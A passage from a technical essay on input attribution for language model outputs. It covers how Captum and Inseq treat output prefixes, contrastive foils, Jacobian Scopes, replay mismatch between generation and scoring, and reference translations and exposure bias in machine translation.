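Captum appends the earlier output tokens to the prompt before it runs the model, so they do affect the prediction. It starts again for each target token, with an input that is one token longer each time. The Captum source code, apparently from a different release than the current documentation, shows that the resulting scores at first cover the whole extended input. The program then cuts off the part that belongs to the output prefix. In a Captum tutorial, a prompt of 18 tokens and a target output of 15 tokens give a matrix of 15 rows and 18 columns, so even the last row has scores for the prompt alone. (The tutorial prints these dimensions for a method that deletes tokens instead of taking gradients, but the gradient results have the same layout.)

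An example in the 2024 Inseq paper shows how much can be lost by cutting off the output prefix. The model continues the prompt "To innovate one should" with "think outside the box". The score of "innovate" is 0.7 in the row for "think", then falls to 0.45 for "outside", 0.2 for "the" and 0.15 for "box". Most of the importance shifts to the earlier words of the idiom, while the probability of the next token rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Without the output prefix, the row for "box" would contain only the small scores of the prompt tokens and omit the main influence on the prediction.

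Inseq divides the scores for each output token by their total, so that they sum to one. Raw norms of 0.1 and 0.1 therefore become 0.5 and 0.5, and so do raw norms of 10 and 10. The drop in the share for "innovate" from 0.7 to 0.15 could mean that its influence weakened, or that its influence held steady while that of other words grew. Distinguishing the two requires the raw values, which Inseq keeps. For a translation with 13 source tokens and 12 output tokens, it stores an array of 13 × 12 × 512 numbers, one for each coordinate of each source embedding at each step. It computes the norms and shares only when it displays the result.

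Captum adds up its rows to get the result for the whole output. For gradient times input, this sum equals the score from a single backward pass from the whole text's log-probability, because that log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Positive and negative scores can cancel in the total, but the separate rows remain available.

Captum also lets users choose between one pass over the whole text and a token-by-token run that imitates generation, but only for methods that alter the prompt instead of taking gradients. The two would give the same logits in exact arithmetic, but according to Captum's documentation, they can differ slightly because of mechanisms such as the cache.

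Captum and Inseq can rank the same tokens differently even from identical gradients. In the toy model of the first section, multiplying gradient and embedding coordinate by coordinate gave $(6, 0)$ for token $a$ and $(6, -4)$ for token $b$. Captum adds the coordinates with their signs, which gives 6 for $a$ and 2 for $b$. A norm, which Sarti and colleagues used for gradient times input in their 2023 experiments, gives 6 for $a$ and 7.2 for $b$. Token $a$ therefore ranks first with the signed sum and second with the norm, although both methods are called "gradient times input". Inseq also lets the user select a signed sum, which makes its scores comparable with Captum's before normalisation.

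## How does the explanation depend on the target token and the quantity differentiated?

Inseq and Captum differentiate a probability or log-probability by default, but users can choose other quantities, such as a token's logit or the difference between two logits. An input token can get a large score from one of these quantities and zero from another, even when the prompt, the output prefix and the target token stay the same.

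### Four quantities for one prediction

Suppose a model has three candidates for the next token, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Take one input token and treat its embedding as a single number $x$. At the current input, the logits of $a$ and $b$ rise by 2 per unit of $x$, and the logit of $c$ doesn't change. The softmax function gives the other derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial \ell_a}{\partial x} - \sum_v p_v \frac{\partial \ell_v}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_a}{\partial x} = p_a\,\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial x}$$

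The sum is the average rise over all candidates, $0.6 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.8$.

| Scored quantity | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of $a$ | 2 | 2 |
| Log-probability of $a$ | 2 − 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of $a$ | 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Logit of $a$ minus logit of $b$ | 2 − 2 | 0 |
| Logit of $a$ minus logit of $c$ | 2 − 0 | 2 |

This input token helps to rule out $c$ but does not affect the choice between $a$ and $b$. Raising $x$ by 0.1 lowers the probability of $c$ from 0.100 to 0.083. The probability of $a$ rises from 0.600 to 0.611 and that of $b$ from 0.300 to 0.306, so $a$ stays exactly twice as likely as $b$. The score for the log-probability of $a$ is small because the probability of $c$ was already low. A logit difference equals the logarithm of the odds between two tokens, so it does not depend on any other candidate.

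Probability and log-probability give the same ranking of input tokens, because their scores differ only by the factor $p_a$. Once a program divides each row by its total, as Inseq does, the two rows are identical. The choice matters when someone compares or adds raw rows for different target tokens.

The gradient of a single logit can change even when the model's probabilities do not. Suppose we alter the model so that $x$ also adds 5 per unit to every logit. The three rates become 7, 7 and 5, but the probabilities stay the same for every input. The score for the logit of $a$ rises from 2 to 7, while the other four scores in the table do not change. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes from this that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

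*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by altering VGG19, an image classifier, so that every logit depends strongly on one corner of a late layer. This badly distorts heatmaps computed from logits but doesn't change those computed from probabilities. The alteration was deliberate, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two ordinary training runs could also produce models with the same outputs but different logit gradients. Part of a logit score may therefore have nothing to do with the model's predictions, although this doesn't show that logit scores are wrong for any particular language model.

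### What happens when the model is nearly certain

We can rewrite the gradient of the log-probability as a product:

$$\nabla \log p_a = (1 - p_a)\left(\nabla \ell_a - \sum_{v \neq a} \frac{p_v}{1 - p_a}\,\nabla \ell_v\right)$$

The bracket compares the target with the average alternative, weighting each alternative by its share of the remaining probability. In the example this is $2 - (0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 0) = 0.5$, and multiplying by 0.4 gives the score of 0.2 again. As $p_a$ approaches 1, the factor in front approaches zero, so in practice the whole row vanishes. The gradient of the probability has an extra factor of $p_a$, so it also vanishes for very improbable targets.

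This is saturation in the softmax, and it can occur even if the rest of the network is perfectly linear. Suppose there are only two candidates and the target's logit is 7 higher than the other's, which gives it a probability of 0.999. Suppose also that one input token supplies 6 of those 7 units, in direct proportion to its embedding. Deleting that token would cut the probability to 0.73 and the log-probability by 0.31. But gradient times input for the log-probability gives the token a score of only $0.0009 \times 6 = 0.005$. For the logit difference, it gives the correct contribution of 6. (Integrated gradients of the log-probability, with a zero baseline for this token, would recover the 0.31.)

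This factor makes improbable tokens dominate a whole-sequence score. For example, suppose an answer has eight tokens with probability 0.99 and two with probability 0.5, and the brackets are all equal. The eight confident tokens contribute $8 \times 0.01 = 0.08$ to the total, while the two uncertain ones contribute $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is 93% of the score.

Those tokens may not be the ones a reader cares about. A model asked for the capital of Australia might give "Canberra" a probability near 1 but split its probability between opening with "It is" and "The capital is". Attribution for the whole-sequence score would then mostly reflect the opening words. That weighting is right for finding out how a slight change to the prompt would affect the probability of that exact sentence. To explain why the model named Canberra, it makes more sense to select "Canberra" alone and compare it with,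 say, "Sydney".

### Why this token rather than that one

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, introduced this kind of comparison for language models. They call the alternative token the foil. Their opening example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input gives the highest score to "from", the word just before the prediction. That word calls for a verb in "-ing", but thousands of other verbs would also fit. The contrastive explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

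To compute the scores, Yin and Neubig subtract the foil's output from the target's before taking the gradient. For gradient times input with logits, the score of input token $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \nabla_{x_i}(\ell_{\text{target}} - \ell_{\text{foil}}) \cdot x_i$$

Subtracting the foil token's logit from the target's cancels any shift common to all logits, which would affect a single logit. If the attribution score is linear in the gradient, the score for this difference equals the target's score minus the foil's. This does not hold for gradient norms, because the norm of a difference between two vectors is generally not the difference between their norms.

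They also tried the method on translation, where the output prefix mattered. In one example, a model translates "You cannot bring your dog here" into French and uses *votre*, the polite form of "your". The ordinary explanation highlights only English words. With the familiar form *ton* as the foil, the explanation also highlights *Vous* and *pouvez*, two polite forms already in the French prefix.

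Yin and Neubig tested the idea more systematically with BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ by a word, where one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. They wrote rules to mark the evidence, meaning the word that determines which sentence is grammatical. In "Katherine can't help herself", for instance, "Katherine" is the evidence for "herself" over "himself". They then measured how high each explanation ranked the evidence among the input tokens, using the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the evidence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

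The table gives their results for gradient times input on five of the 11 sentence types, with the target token in bold. Distance is the average number of tokens from the evidence to the target across sentences of that type.

| Example | Evidence | Distance | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine can't help **herself** | Katherine | 2.94 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
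| Phillip was lifting this **mouse** | this | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Tracy praises those lucky **guys** | those | 2.05 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Jeffrey **hasn't** criticized Donald | Jeffrey | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| A sketch of lights **doesn't** appear | sketch | 3.94 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Yin and Neubig conclude that contrastive explanations align better overall, especially when the evidence is far from the target. This seems right for GPT-2, where contrast improved the results for seven sentence types and worsened them for four. In those four, the evidence is almost always the word just before the target. An ordinary explanation that usually highlights the preceding word scores almost perfectly on "this mouse", so its 0.98 there is poor evidence that it reflects the grammar.

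The results for GPT-Neo, a similar but larger model, are much less convincing. With gradient times input, contrast made the ranking worse for eight of the 11 types. The average over all types went from 0.56 to 0.57, which is what random scores achieve. When Yin and Neubig deleted input tokens instead of taking gradients, contrast raised GPT-Neo's average from 0.61 to 0.73. The problem therefore seems to be gradient times input on this model, and choosing a good foil doesn't fix it.

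They also ran a user study with ten graduate students in machine learning. Participants saw a text and two candidate words, such as "summer" and "winter", and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. Some also saw an explanation. The study collected 4,000 guesses, balanced so that GPT-2's choice was wrong half the time.

| Explanation | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Judged useful |
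|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Deletion | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive deletion | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Contrastive explanations raised participants' accuracy in predicting the model by about 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold. When GPT-2 was wrong, participants still did little better than chance. They liked contrastive explanations more than this small gain would suggest, at least for deletion.

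Every prediction has as many contrastive explanations as there are possible foils, so a user has to choose a foil. Yin and Neubig computed explanations for the same target against 10,000 foils and grouped the foils whose explanations were similar. One group for the target "he" contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers", and one group for "page" consisted largely of plural nouns. This suggests that a foil isolates one kind of decision, such as gender or number, and that closely related foils give similar heatmaps.

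### What later work added

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, also asked why a model predicts a target token rather than a foil, but they decomposed the logit instead of taking its gradient. A transformer's final logit is a sum of contributions from its layers, and they split each attention layer's contribution among the tokens it drew on. Vectors in later layers mix information from several input tokens, so their method, ALTI-Logit, also estimates how much of each vector comes from each input token. If two intermediate vectors add 10 and 4 to a logit, and an input token makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, that token gets $5 + 1 = 6$. Subtracting the token's contribution to the foil's logit from its contribution to the target's logit gives its contrastive score.

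In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, GPT-2 Small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1% after "A report about the Impressionists", a logit difference of 3.1. ALTI-Logit credits "report", the singular subject. Contrastive gradient norm, gradient times input and deletion all miss it and disagree with one another. On BLiMP and two further datasets, ALTI-Logit ranked the grammatical evidence higher than these alternatives did, across several models. But the comparison measures agreement with the words a grammarian would point to, and a model may get the verb right for some other reason. The researchers recognised a version of this problem and dropped two sentence types because in "Many people have", the model could rely on either "Many" or "people".

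Sarti and colleagues used contrastive gradients to find where in a network a fact is stored. For "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", they took the gradient of the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" and stopped the backward pass at intermediate layers. Averaged over 1,000 such statements, the scores for GPT-2 XL resembled results from earlier experiments that corrupted and restored parts of the network. The gradient method needs only one forward and one backward pass, but it lacks the causal guarantees of those experiments.

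### "She" on its own, and "she" against "he"

The same team's study of Turkish pronouns shows how changing the target can change which word appears to be the evidence. Turkish has a single pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it". The team put 49 occupations into the sentence "O bir ___" ("He/She is a ___") and had a model translate each sentence into English. The model chose "she" for only five.

They first computed attribution scores for the English pronoun the model produced. They ranked the occupations by these scores and compared the ranking with how far each occupation departs from an even split of men and women in US labour statistics. Next they correlated the differences between the scores for "she" and "he" with the percentage of women in each occupation. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. An asterisk marks results with $p < 0.05$.

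| | Pronoun alone: score of *o* | Pronoun alone: score of occupation | "She" against "he": score of *o* | "She" against "he": score of occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | −0.16 | 0.25* | 0.23* | −0.00 |
| Gradient times input | −0.11 | 0.22* | 0.22* | −0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

When the explanation targets the chosen pronoun alone, the correlation with the labour statistics appears at the occupation, as one would expect if the model relies on stereotypes. When it targets the contrast between "she" and "he", the correlation appears at the Turkish pronoun, which is the same word in every sentence. The model's probability for the chosen pronoun had a correlation of 0.01 with the labour statistics, while the contrast between the two pronouns' probabilities had a correlation of −0.44, the strongest in the study. Sarti and colleagues take this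 as support for using contrastive methods to uncover bias.

The probabilities support that conclusion, but the attribution scores are harder to interpret. The two comparisons use different labour statistics, so the target isn't the only thing that changed. The study also took the norm of each gradient before comparing "she" with "he", whereas Yin and Neubig differentiate the contrast itself.

If "she" and "he" share nearly all the probability, like "yes" and "no" in the earlier example, the gradients of their probabilities are almost exact opposites, with nearly equal norms. If the study scored probabilities, which is Inseq's default, the difference between the norms would then be close to zero however strongly the occupation influenced the choice of pronoun. This might explain the near-zero correlations for the occupation, though not the positive ones for *o*. A gradient of the logit difference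 would avoid this problem. The correlations are also weak, and Sarti and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of their software, not as a definitive measurement of bias.

### One token, the whole distribution, or the model's confidence

While a foil limits the question to two tokens, *Jacobian Scopes*, by Liu and colleagues, extends it to the whole next-token distribution. The model's last layer produces a vector $y$, and a matrix $W$ turns it into logits, $Wy$. Any direction $v$ in the space of $y$ gives a single number, $v \cdot y$. An input token's score is the norm of the gradient of $v \cdot y$ with respect to that token's embedding. To first order, this is the largest change in $v \cdot y$ that a unit-length change in the embedding could cause. The paper's three methods differ only in their choice of $v$.

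| Method | What it explains | Direction $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | Logit of one target token | The target token's row of $W$ |
| Fisher Scope | The whole next-token distribution | The direction in which a small step changes the distribution most |
| Temperature Scope | The model's confidence | The direction of $y$ itself |

Semantic Scope is the familiar gradient norm of a logit. In one example, it traces the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South".

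The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution and the one after a small change to the input measures how far the whole distribution moves, but differentiating it at the original input always gives zero. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so the original input is a minimum. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, raising $x$ by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.0017, and raising it by 0.05 gives 0.0004. Halving the step leaves about a quarter of the divergence, so the divergence per unit of $x$ approaches zero as the step shrinks.

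Only the curvature remains, and it is the Fisher information. For a single number $x$, it equals the variance of the logits' rates of change, weighted by the candidates' probabilities. Here that is $0.6 \times 2^2 + 0.3 \times 2^2 - 1.8^2 = 0.36$, and the divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.36 \times (\text{step})^2$. Adding 5, or any other constant, to all the rates would leave the variance at 0.36.

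Computing the full quantity for a real model would take many backward passes. Fisher Scope keeps only the most sensitive direction, so it needs only one pass. On a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters, that direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, so it does not fully capture the sensitivity of the whole distribution. But using as many as 256 directions improved the test results only marginally.

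Temperature Scope explains the length of $y$. If $y$ doubles in length without changing direction, all the logits double, and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Liu and colleagues show that lengthening $y$ always lowers the entropy if the logits stay in proportion. A change to an input token usually changes the proportions too, and Temperature Scope does not measure that part of the effect.

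The method was designed mainly for predicting series of numbers. In one test, a LLaMA model continued a chaotic time series written as two-digit numbers, and its prediction formed a bell-shaped curve over about 20 of them. Explaining the logit of "84", the correct value, highlighted only the inputs that favoured 84 over its neighbours, and so missed what had shaped the curve as a whole.

For a quantitative test, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 passages each from LAMBADA, a set of stories whose last word is predictable only from the wider context, and IWSLT2017, a set of German talks with English translations. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of the input tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct last word fell. The table gives the average fall for three of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, where a larger fall is better.

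| Scores from | LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.19 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| Gradient times input | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.30 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.32 | 1.41 | 1.20 |

Fisher or Temperature Scope significantly beat the better of the two older methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients won on Gemma-3 4B with IWSLT2017. The winning margins were small, between 0.03 and 0.16. For each combination, Liu and colleagues picked the best of their three methods and the better of the two older ones using the same passages as for the test. This slightly favours their own methods, because there were more of them to choose from. When they replaced tokens with a padding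 token instead of zeros, one of their methods came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations, although nearly everything tied on the smaller Gemma model.

Fisher and Temperature Scope don't use the target token, yet they perform at least as well as methods that use it on a test that measures that token's probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are the same ones its likely predictions depend on.

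A simpler reason may be that all the target-specific methods in the comparison differentiate the raw logit, which includes shifts common to every token, whereas the test measures log-probability, which those shifts don't affect. Gradients of the log-probability or of a logit difference would have made a fairer comparison. Without them, it is hard to tell whether ignoring the target helps or whether the raw logit just represents the target poorly.

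### An answer and the model's explanation of it

The target can also be a different text, such as a model's explanation of its answer instead of the answer itself. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* tests whether the explanation draws on the same parts of the question as the answer did. Two LLaMA models answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets and then wrote five explanations for each answer. The study scored the words of the question once for the log-probability of the answer and once for that of the explanation, then compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. It covers more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations.

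The rankings agreed only partly. With LIME, which estimates importance by masking random sets of words, the mean correlation was between 0.11 and 0.22, depending on the model and dataset. With a version of integrated gradients, it was between 0.39 and 0.46. Agreement barely depended on whether the answer was right, since the correlations for correct and incorrect answers differed by about 0.01 at most.

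Explanations of the same answer varied considerably. In one example, a model picked "windy" for a question about sailing, and the words "sails" and "windy" influenced the answer most. The explanation with the highest correlation (0.25) was that wind fills the sails, while the one with the lowest (0.08) was mainly about calm seas.

A low correlation may mean that the explanation misrepresents the answer, as the study assumes, but it could also reflect other differences between the two target outputs. The explanations can run to 400 tokens, while the answer is a short choice among given options. Uncertain tokens weigh most in any whole-sequence score, and in a long sampled text many of them will be choices of phrasing. Attribution for an accurate explanation could therefore rank the question's words quite differently from attribution for the answer. Without a reference value from explanations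 known to be accurate, it is hard to say whether a correlation of 0.2 or 0.4 is low.

The attribution method matters at least as much. When LIME and integrated gradients each ranked the five explanations of an answer by how well they matched it, the two methods agreed on the best one about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. The study calls this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five candidates would give the same figures. Training models on LIME scores to make their explanations more consistent improved consistency as measured by LIME, but the gains largely failed to carry over to integrated gradients, and the reverse was also true.

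## Does it matter who wrote the fixed output?

The computation is the same whoever wrote the target output, but what the scores mean depends on the writer. If the model wrote it, the scores describe predictions the model made while generating the text. A translator or developer may instead have written text that the model would not have produced, so the scores then describe predictions in a context the model might never have reached by itself, often for tokens it would not have picked.

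### Replaying the model's own output

When a program feeds a model's own output back to it, each position should give exactly the logits it gave during generation. This follows from the mask that blocks later positions. Let $h_i^{(l)}$ be the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, with $h_i^{(0)}$ the token's embedding. Each layer computes

$$h_i^{(l)} = F_l\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}\big)$$

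with no input from positions after $i$. If the first $i$ tokens are the same in two runs, their embeddings are the same, so the first layer's vectors at these positions are the same, then the second layer's, and so on up to the logits. During generation the text ended at position $i$, while in the replay it continues, but the continuation cannot affect the result.

The gradients agree as well, because both runs apply the same function to the same embeddings. This holds if the weights, token sequence and arithmetic are identical, but in practice the token sequence and arithmetic often differ.

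Most measurements of the gap come from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Usually, one piece of software generates the answers and another reprocesses them to compute gradients. Attribution reprocesses text in the same way, but it computes gradients with respect to the input embeddings instead of the weights.

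### The same text in different tokens

A program that stores an output as text has to split it into tokens again before scoring it, and several token sequences can spell the same text. In an example from *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a model generates "having" as "h" and "aving", but the tokenizer later splits the word into "hav" and "ing". An attribution matrix for the second version has a row for "hav", which the model never generated, and none for "aving". Every later row also has a different token prefix.

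Decoding an output and re-encoding it seems to change its tokens only rarely. Dong and Qin (2026) tested this on sampled outputs from four models in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* Depending on the setting, up to 5.2% of the outputs changed, but never more than 0.08% of the tokens.

To measure how much a change in tokenization matters, they took a small model learning to add three-digit numbers and split about one in 25 of the tokens in its answers in two. This left the text unchanged but moved the resulting training update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch of answers did. Splitting the earliest possible token in each answer moved the update 1.65 times as far as splitting the latest. So gradients can be quite sensitive to tokenization. But these are gradients with respect to the weights, and the rate of splitting was about fifty times the highest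 rate that re-encoding produced, so we can't infer from this result how much a typical heatmap would change.

The remedy is to keep the token numbers. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* gives the rule "never re-encode tokens you've decoded", and vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes an option that makes vLLM, a program for running language models, return the exact tokens of the prompt and the response.

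### Missing templates and end tokens

Chat software wraps each message in a template that marks who is speaking and where a turn ends. If the replay omits the template, the prefix differs at every output position. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training models, warns that rebuilding a conversation from stored messages can change the tokens, remove earlier reasoning or rewrite the model's calls to outside tools. The training update then reflects "a trajectory that never occurred", and an attribution computed on the rebuilt conversation would have the same fault. A marker can also look right in the text but have the wrong tokens. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that a control marker that has leaked into the text comes back as several ordinary tokens instead of the single reserved token.

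The end token is easy to lose because many programs remove it before showing the output. Without it, the matrix has no row for the prediction that ended the output. Sarti and colleagues asked a model whether 3 + 3 equals 6, and it answered "yes" and stopped. The end token's row showed that its prediction relied on the "yes".

### Sampling settings

The probabilities used to score a token often differ from those used to sample it. Many systems divide the logits by a temperature before sampling, or discard all but the most probable candidates, while the scoring program normally uses the unmodified distribution. Yao, Liu and colleagues found that the version of vLLM they tested did not directly return the adjusted probabilities it sampled from, so they modified it to return them.

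The three-candidate example from the previous section shows the effect on attribution. The logits of $a$ and $b$ rose by 2 per unit of the input $x$, and the logit of $c$ did not change.

| Distribution | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Score of $x$ for the log-probability of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Two most probable candidates only | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

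The input only helps to rule out $c$, so its score falls to zero if the sampler discards $c$ anyway (as long as small changes don't alter which candidates the sampler keeps). The unmodified distribution is the right one for questions about the model, and the adjusted distribution is right for questions about the whole system. Using the difference between two logits avoids most of the problem, because temperature multiplies all these scores by the same constant and doesn't change their ranking.

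### Numerical differences

Computers round intermediate results, so the order of operations can change the result. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) notes that generating and training software add up attention terms in different orders, store numbers at different precisions, and combine operations differently. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that a program can keep the intermediate value at high precision if it combines two operations, but may round it if it runs them separately.

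*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two kinds of software compute from the same weights and the same text. The probabilities differ little on average, but for some tokens the gap reaches 1.0, the largest possible value. In a sentence written by Qwen3-8B, the most probable token sometimes changed between generation and replay. An attribution tool could therefore be explaining why the model wrote a token that is only the second most probable in the replay.

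Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show which tokens move most. Let $q$ be a token's probability during generation, $p$ its probability in the replay, and $\varepsilon$ the difference in log-odds between the two. Then

$$\frac{p}{q} - 1 = (1 - p)\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$$

A difference of 0.1 in log-odds changes the probability by about 5% if $p = 0.5$, but by only 0.1% if $p = 0.99$. The size of $\varepsilon$ hardly depended on the model's confidence, so the probabilities of uncertain tokens have the largest relative changes. The factor $1 - p$ also appears in the gradient of the log-probability, so the tokens that dominate a whole-sequence score are those whose probabilities a replay reproduces least well.

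The size of the differences also depends on the type of model. Yu and colleagues found differences close to zero in a model that uses all its weights for every token. They found occasional large differences in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can switch a token to another subnetwork, and the change then spreads through the remaining layers.

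More precise or more consistent arithmetic largely removes the gap. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the mismatch over a whole response grows with its length. With FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds more finely, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) makes both programs use the same order of operations. For Qwen3-8B, the two programs then produced bit-for-bit identical probabilities for every token. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes the same kind of match for a smaller model. These results support the mathematical argument, since the difference disappears when both programs do the same arithmetic.

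All of this concerns probabilities, and gradients may be more or less sensitive. If the software recorded each token's log-probability during generation, a simple way to check the replay is to compare its log-probabilities with the recorded ones. This also catches wrong tokens, a missing template and forgotten sampling settings.

### A human reference as the fixed text

Translation researchers often use a human translation, the reference, as the fixed output so that they can compare every model on the same text. The model may predict different tokens from those in the reference at many positions. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) points out that this limits what we can learn about the model from an explanation of the reference.

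In their example, the reference for a German sentence begins "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen, I should like to begin by thanking". The model's most probable words are "Mr, ladies and gentlemen, first would like to start by thanking", which differ from the reference at four positions. The odd grammar of "first would like" suggests that each prediction was based on the translator's preceding words, not the model's own.

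They also computed gradient scores for the reference words. The word "by" depended more on "begin" than on any other word in the English prefix. That describes the model correctly for this prefix, but the model gave "start" a higher probability than "begin". The difference is probably harmless here because "start" also goes with "by". It would matter more if the translator had structured the sentence differently.

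A heatmap for an entire reference sentence mostly reflects the translator's tokens that the model assigned a low probability, because those tokens dominate the whole-sequence score.

### How the prefix changes the use of the source

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, tested the effect of the prefix. They trained a transformer on a million English–French sentence pairs and gave it three kinds of French prefix: human references, the model's own translations, and unrelated French sentences. They averaged each result over 1,000 sentence pairs that all had the same English length and the same French length, for instance 20 English and 23 French tokens.

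Voita and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation rather than plain gradients. This method starts with an output score and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. The input tokens' shares add up to the original score, so they show what fraction of a prediction came from the English source and what fraction from the French prefix. Voita and colleagues also measured the entropy of the source tokens' shares, which is low when a few tokens account for most of the source's contribution. With four source tokens, the entropy is 0.94 if one has 70% of that contribution and the others have 10% each, and 1.39 if each has 25%.

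| Comparison | Contribution of the source | Entropy of the source shares |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own prefix, compared with the reference | Higher | Lower |
| Unrelated prefix, compared with the reference | Much lower at every position | High and roughly constant |

The model relied more on the English sentence, and on fewer words of it, when it had written the French prefix itself. A single unrelated token at the start greatly reduced the English sentence's contribution.

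Voita and colleagues suggest that the model's translations are simply easier. Earlier studies found that machine translations contain fewer rare words, have simpler syntax and stay closer to the word order of the source. A plain, literal human translation might therefore have much the same effect as the model's own, so the effect is not enough to show that the model recognises its own writing.

Voita and colleagues also departed from teacher-forced attribution by explaining the model's most probable next token at each position, whatever the fixed text had there. For the German sentence above, this would mean explaining "start" after the human prefix instead of "begin". Their results therefore show that who wrote the prefix affects how the model makes its next prediction. Attribution for a reference token adds a second difference, because that token may not be the one the model predicted.

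### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is one explanation for the drop after an unrelated prefix. During training with teacher forcing, a model is given only correct prefixes, so it may learn to rely on them too much. When it later continues from its own mistakes, it may follow the bad prefix instead of using the source.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, connect exposure bias with hallucinations, by which they mean fluent translations unrelated to the source. They trained a German–English model on medical text and tested it on other kinds of text, including law, subtitles and the Koran. A line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth was translated as "Do not drive or use machines." Between 33% and 35% of the translations of non-medical text were hallucinations, depending on a training setting, compared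 with 1–2% for medical text.

They then used teacher forcing to score the correct translations and random medical sentences of the same length. Outside the medical domain, the model gave clearly higher probabilities to the correct translations only for the first few tokens. After that, it gave both similar probabilities. If a token late in a fixed text has a high probability, that is therefore poor evidence that the source supports it, since the prefix alone may be enough to predict it.

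Wang and Sennrich also trained models on the models' own complete translations, which exposed them to their own mistakes. This reduced hallucinations from 35% to 29% in one setting and from 33% to 26% in the other. Voita and colleagues found that models trained this way used the source more when given an unrelated prefix. Hallucinations remained common, though, so exposure bias seems to be only part of the cause.

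I don't expect these numbers to carry over to current chat models. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on text it has generated, which should weaken exposure bias, though I infer this from the training method, not from a measurement.

### Text that someone wants to ask about

The fixed output can also be text that nobody expects the model to write, such as a correct answer it failed to give or a harmful one it should avoid. Sequence Salience lets a developer enter such text. Tenney and colleagues say the question then changes from "why did it predict this" to "what would make it predict this". They suggest using the heatmap to find parts of the prompt that need strengthening or could cause trouble.

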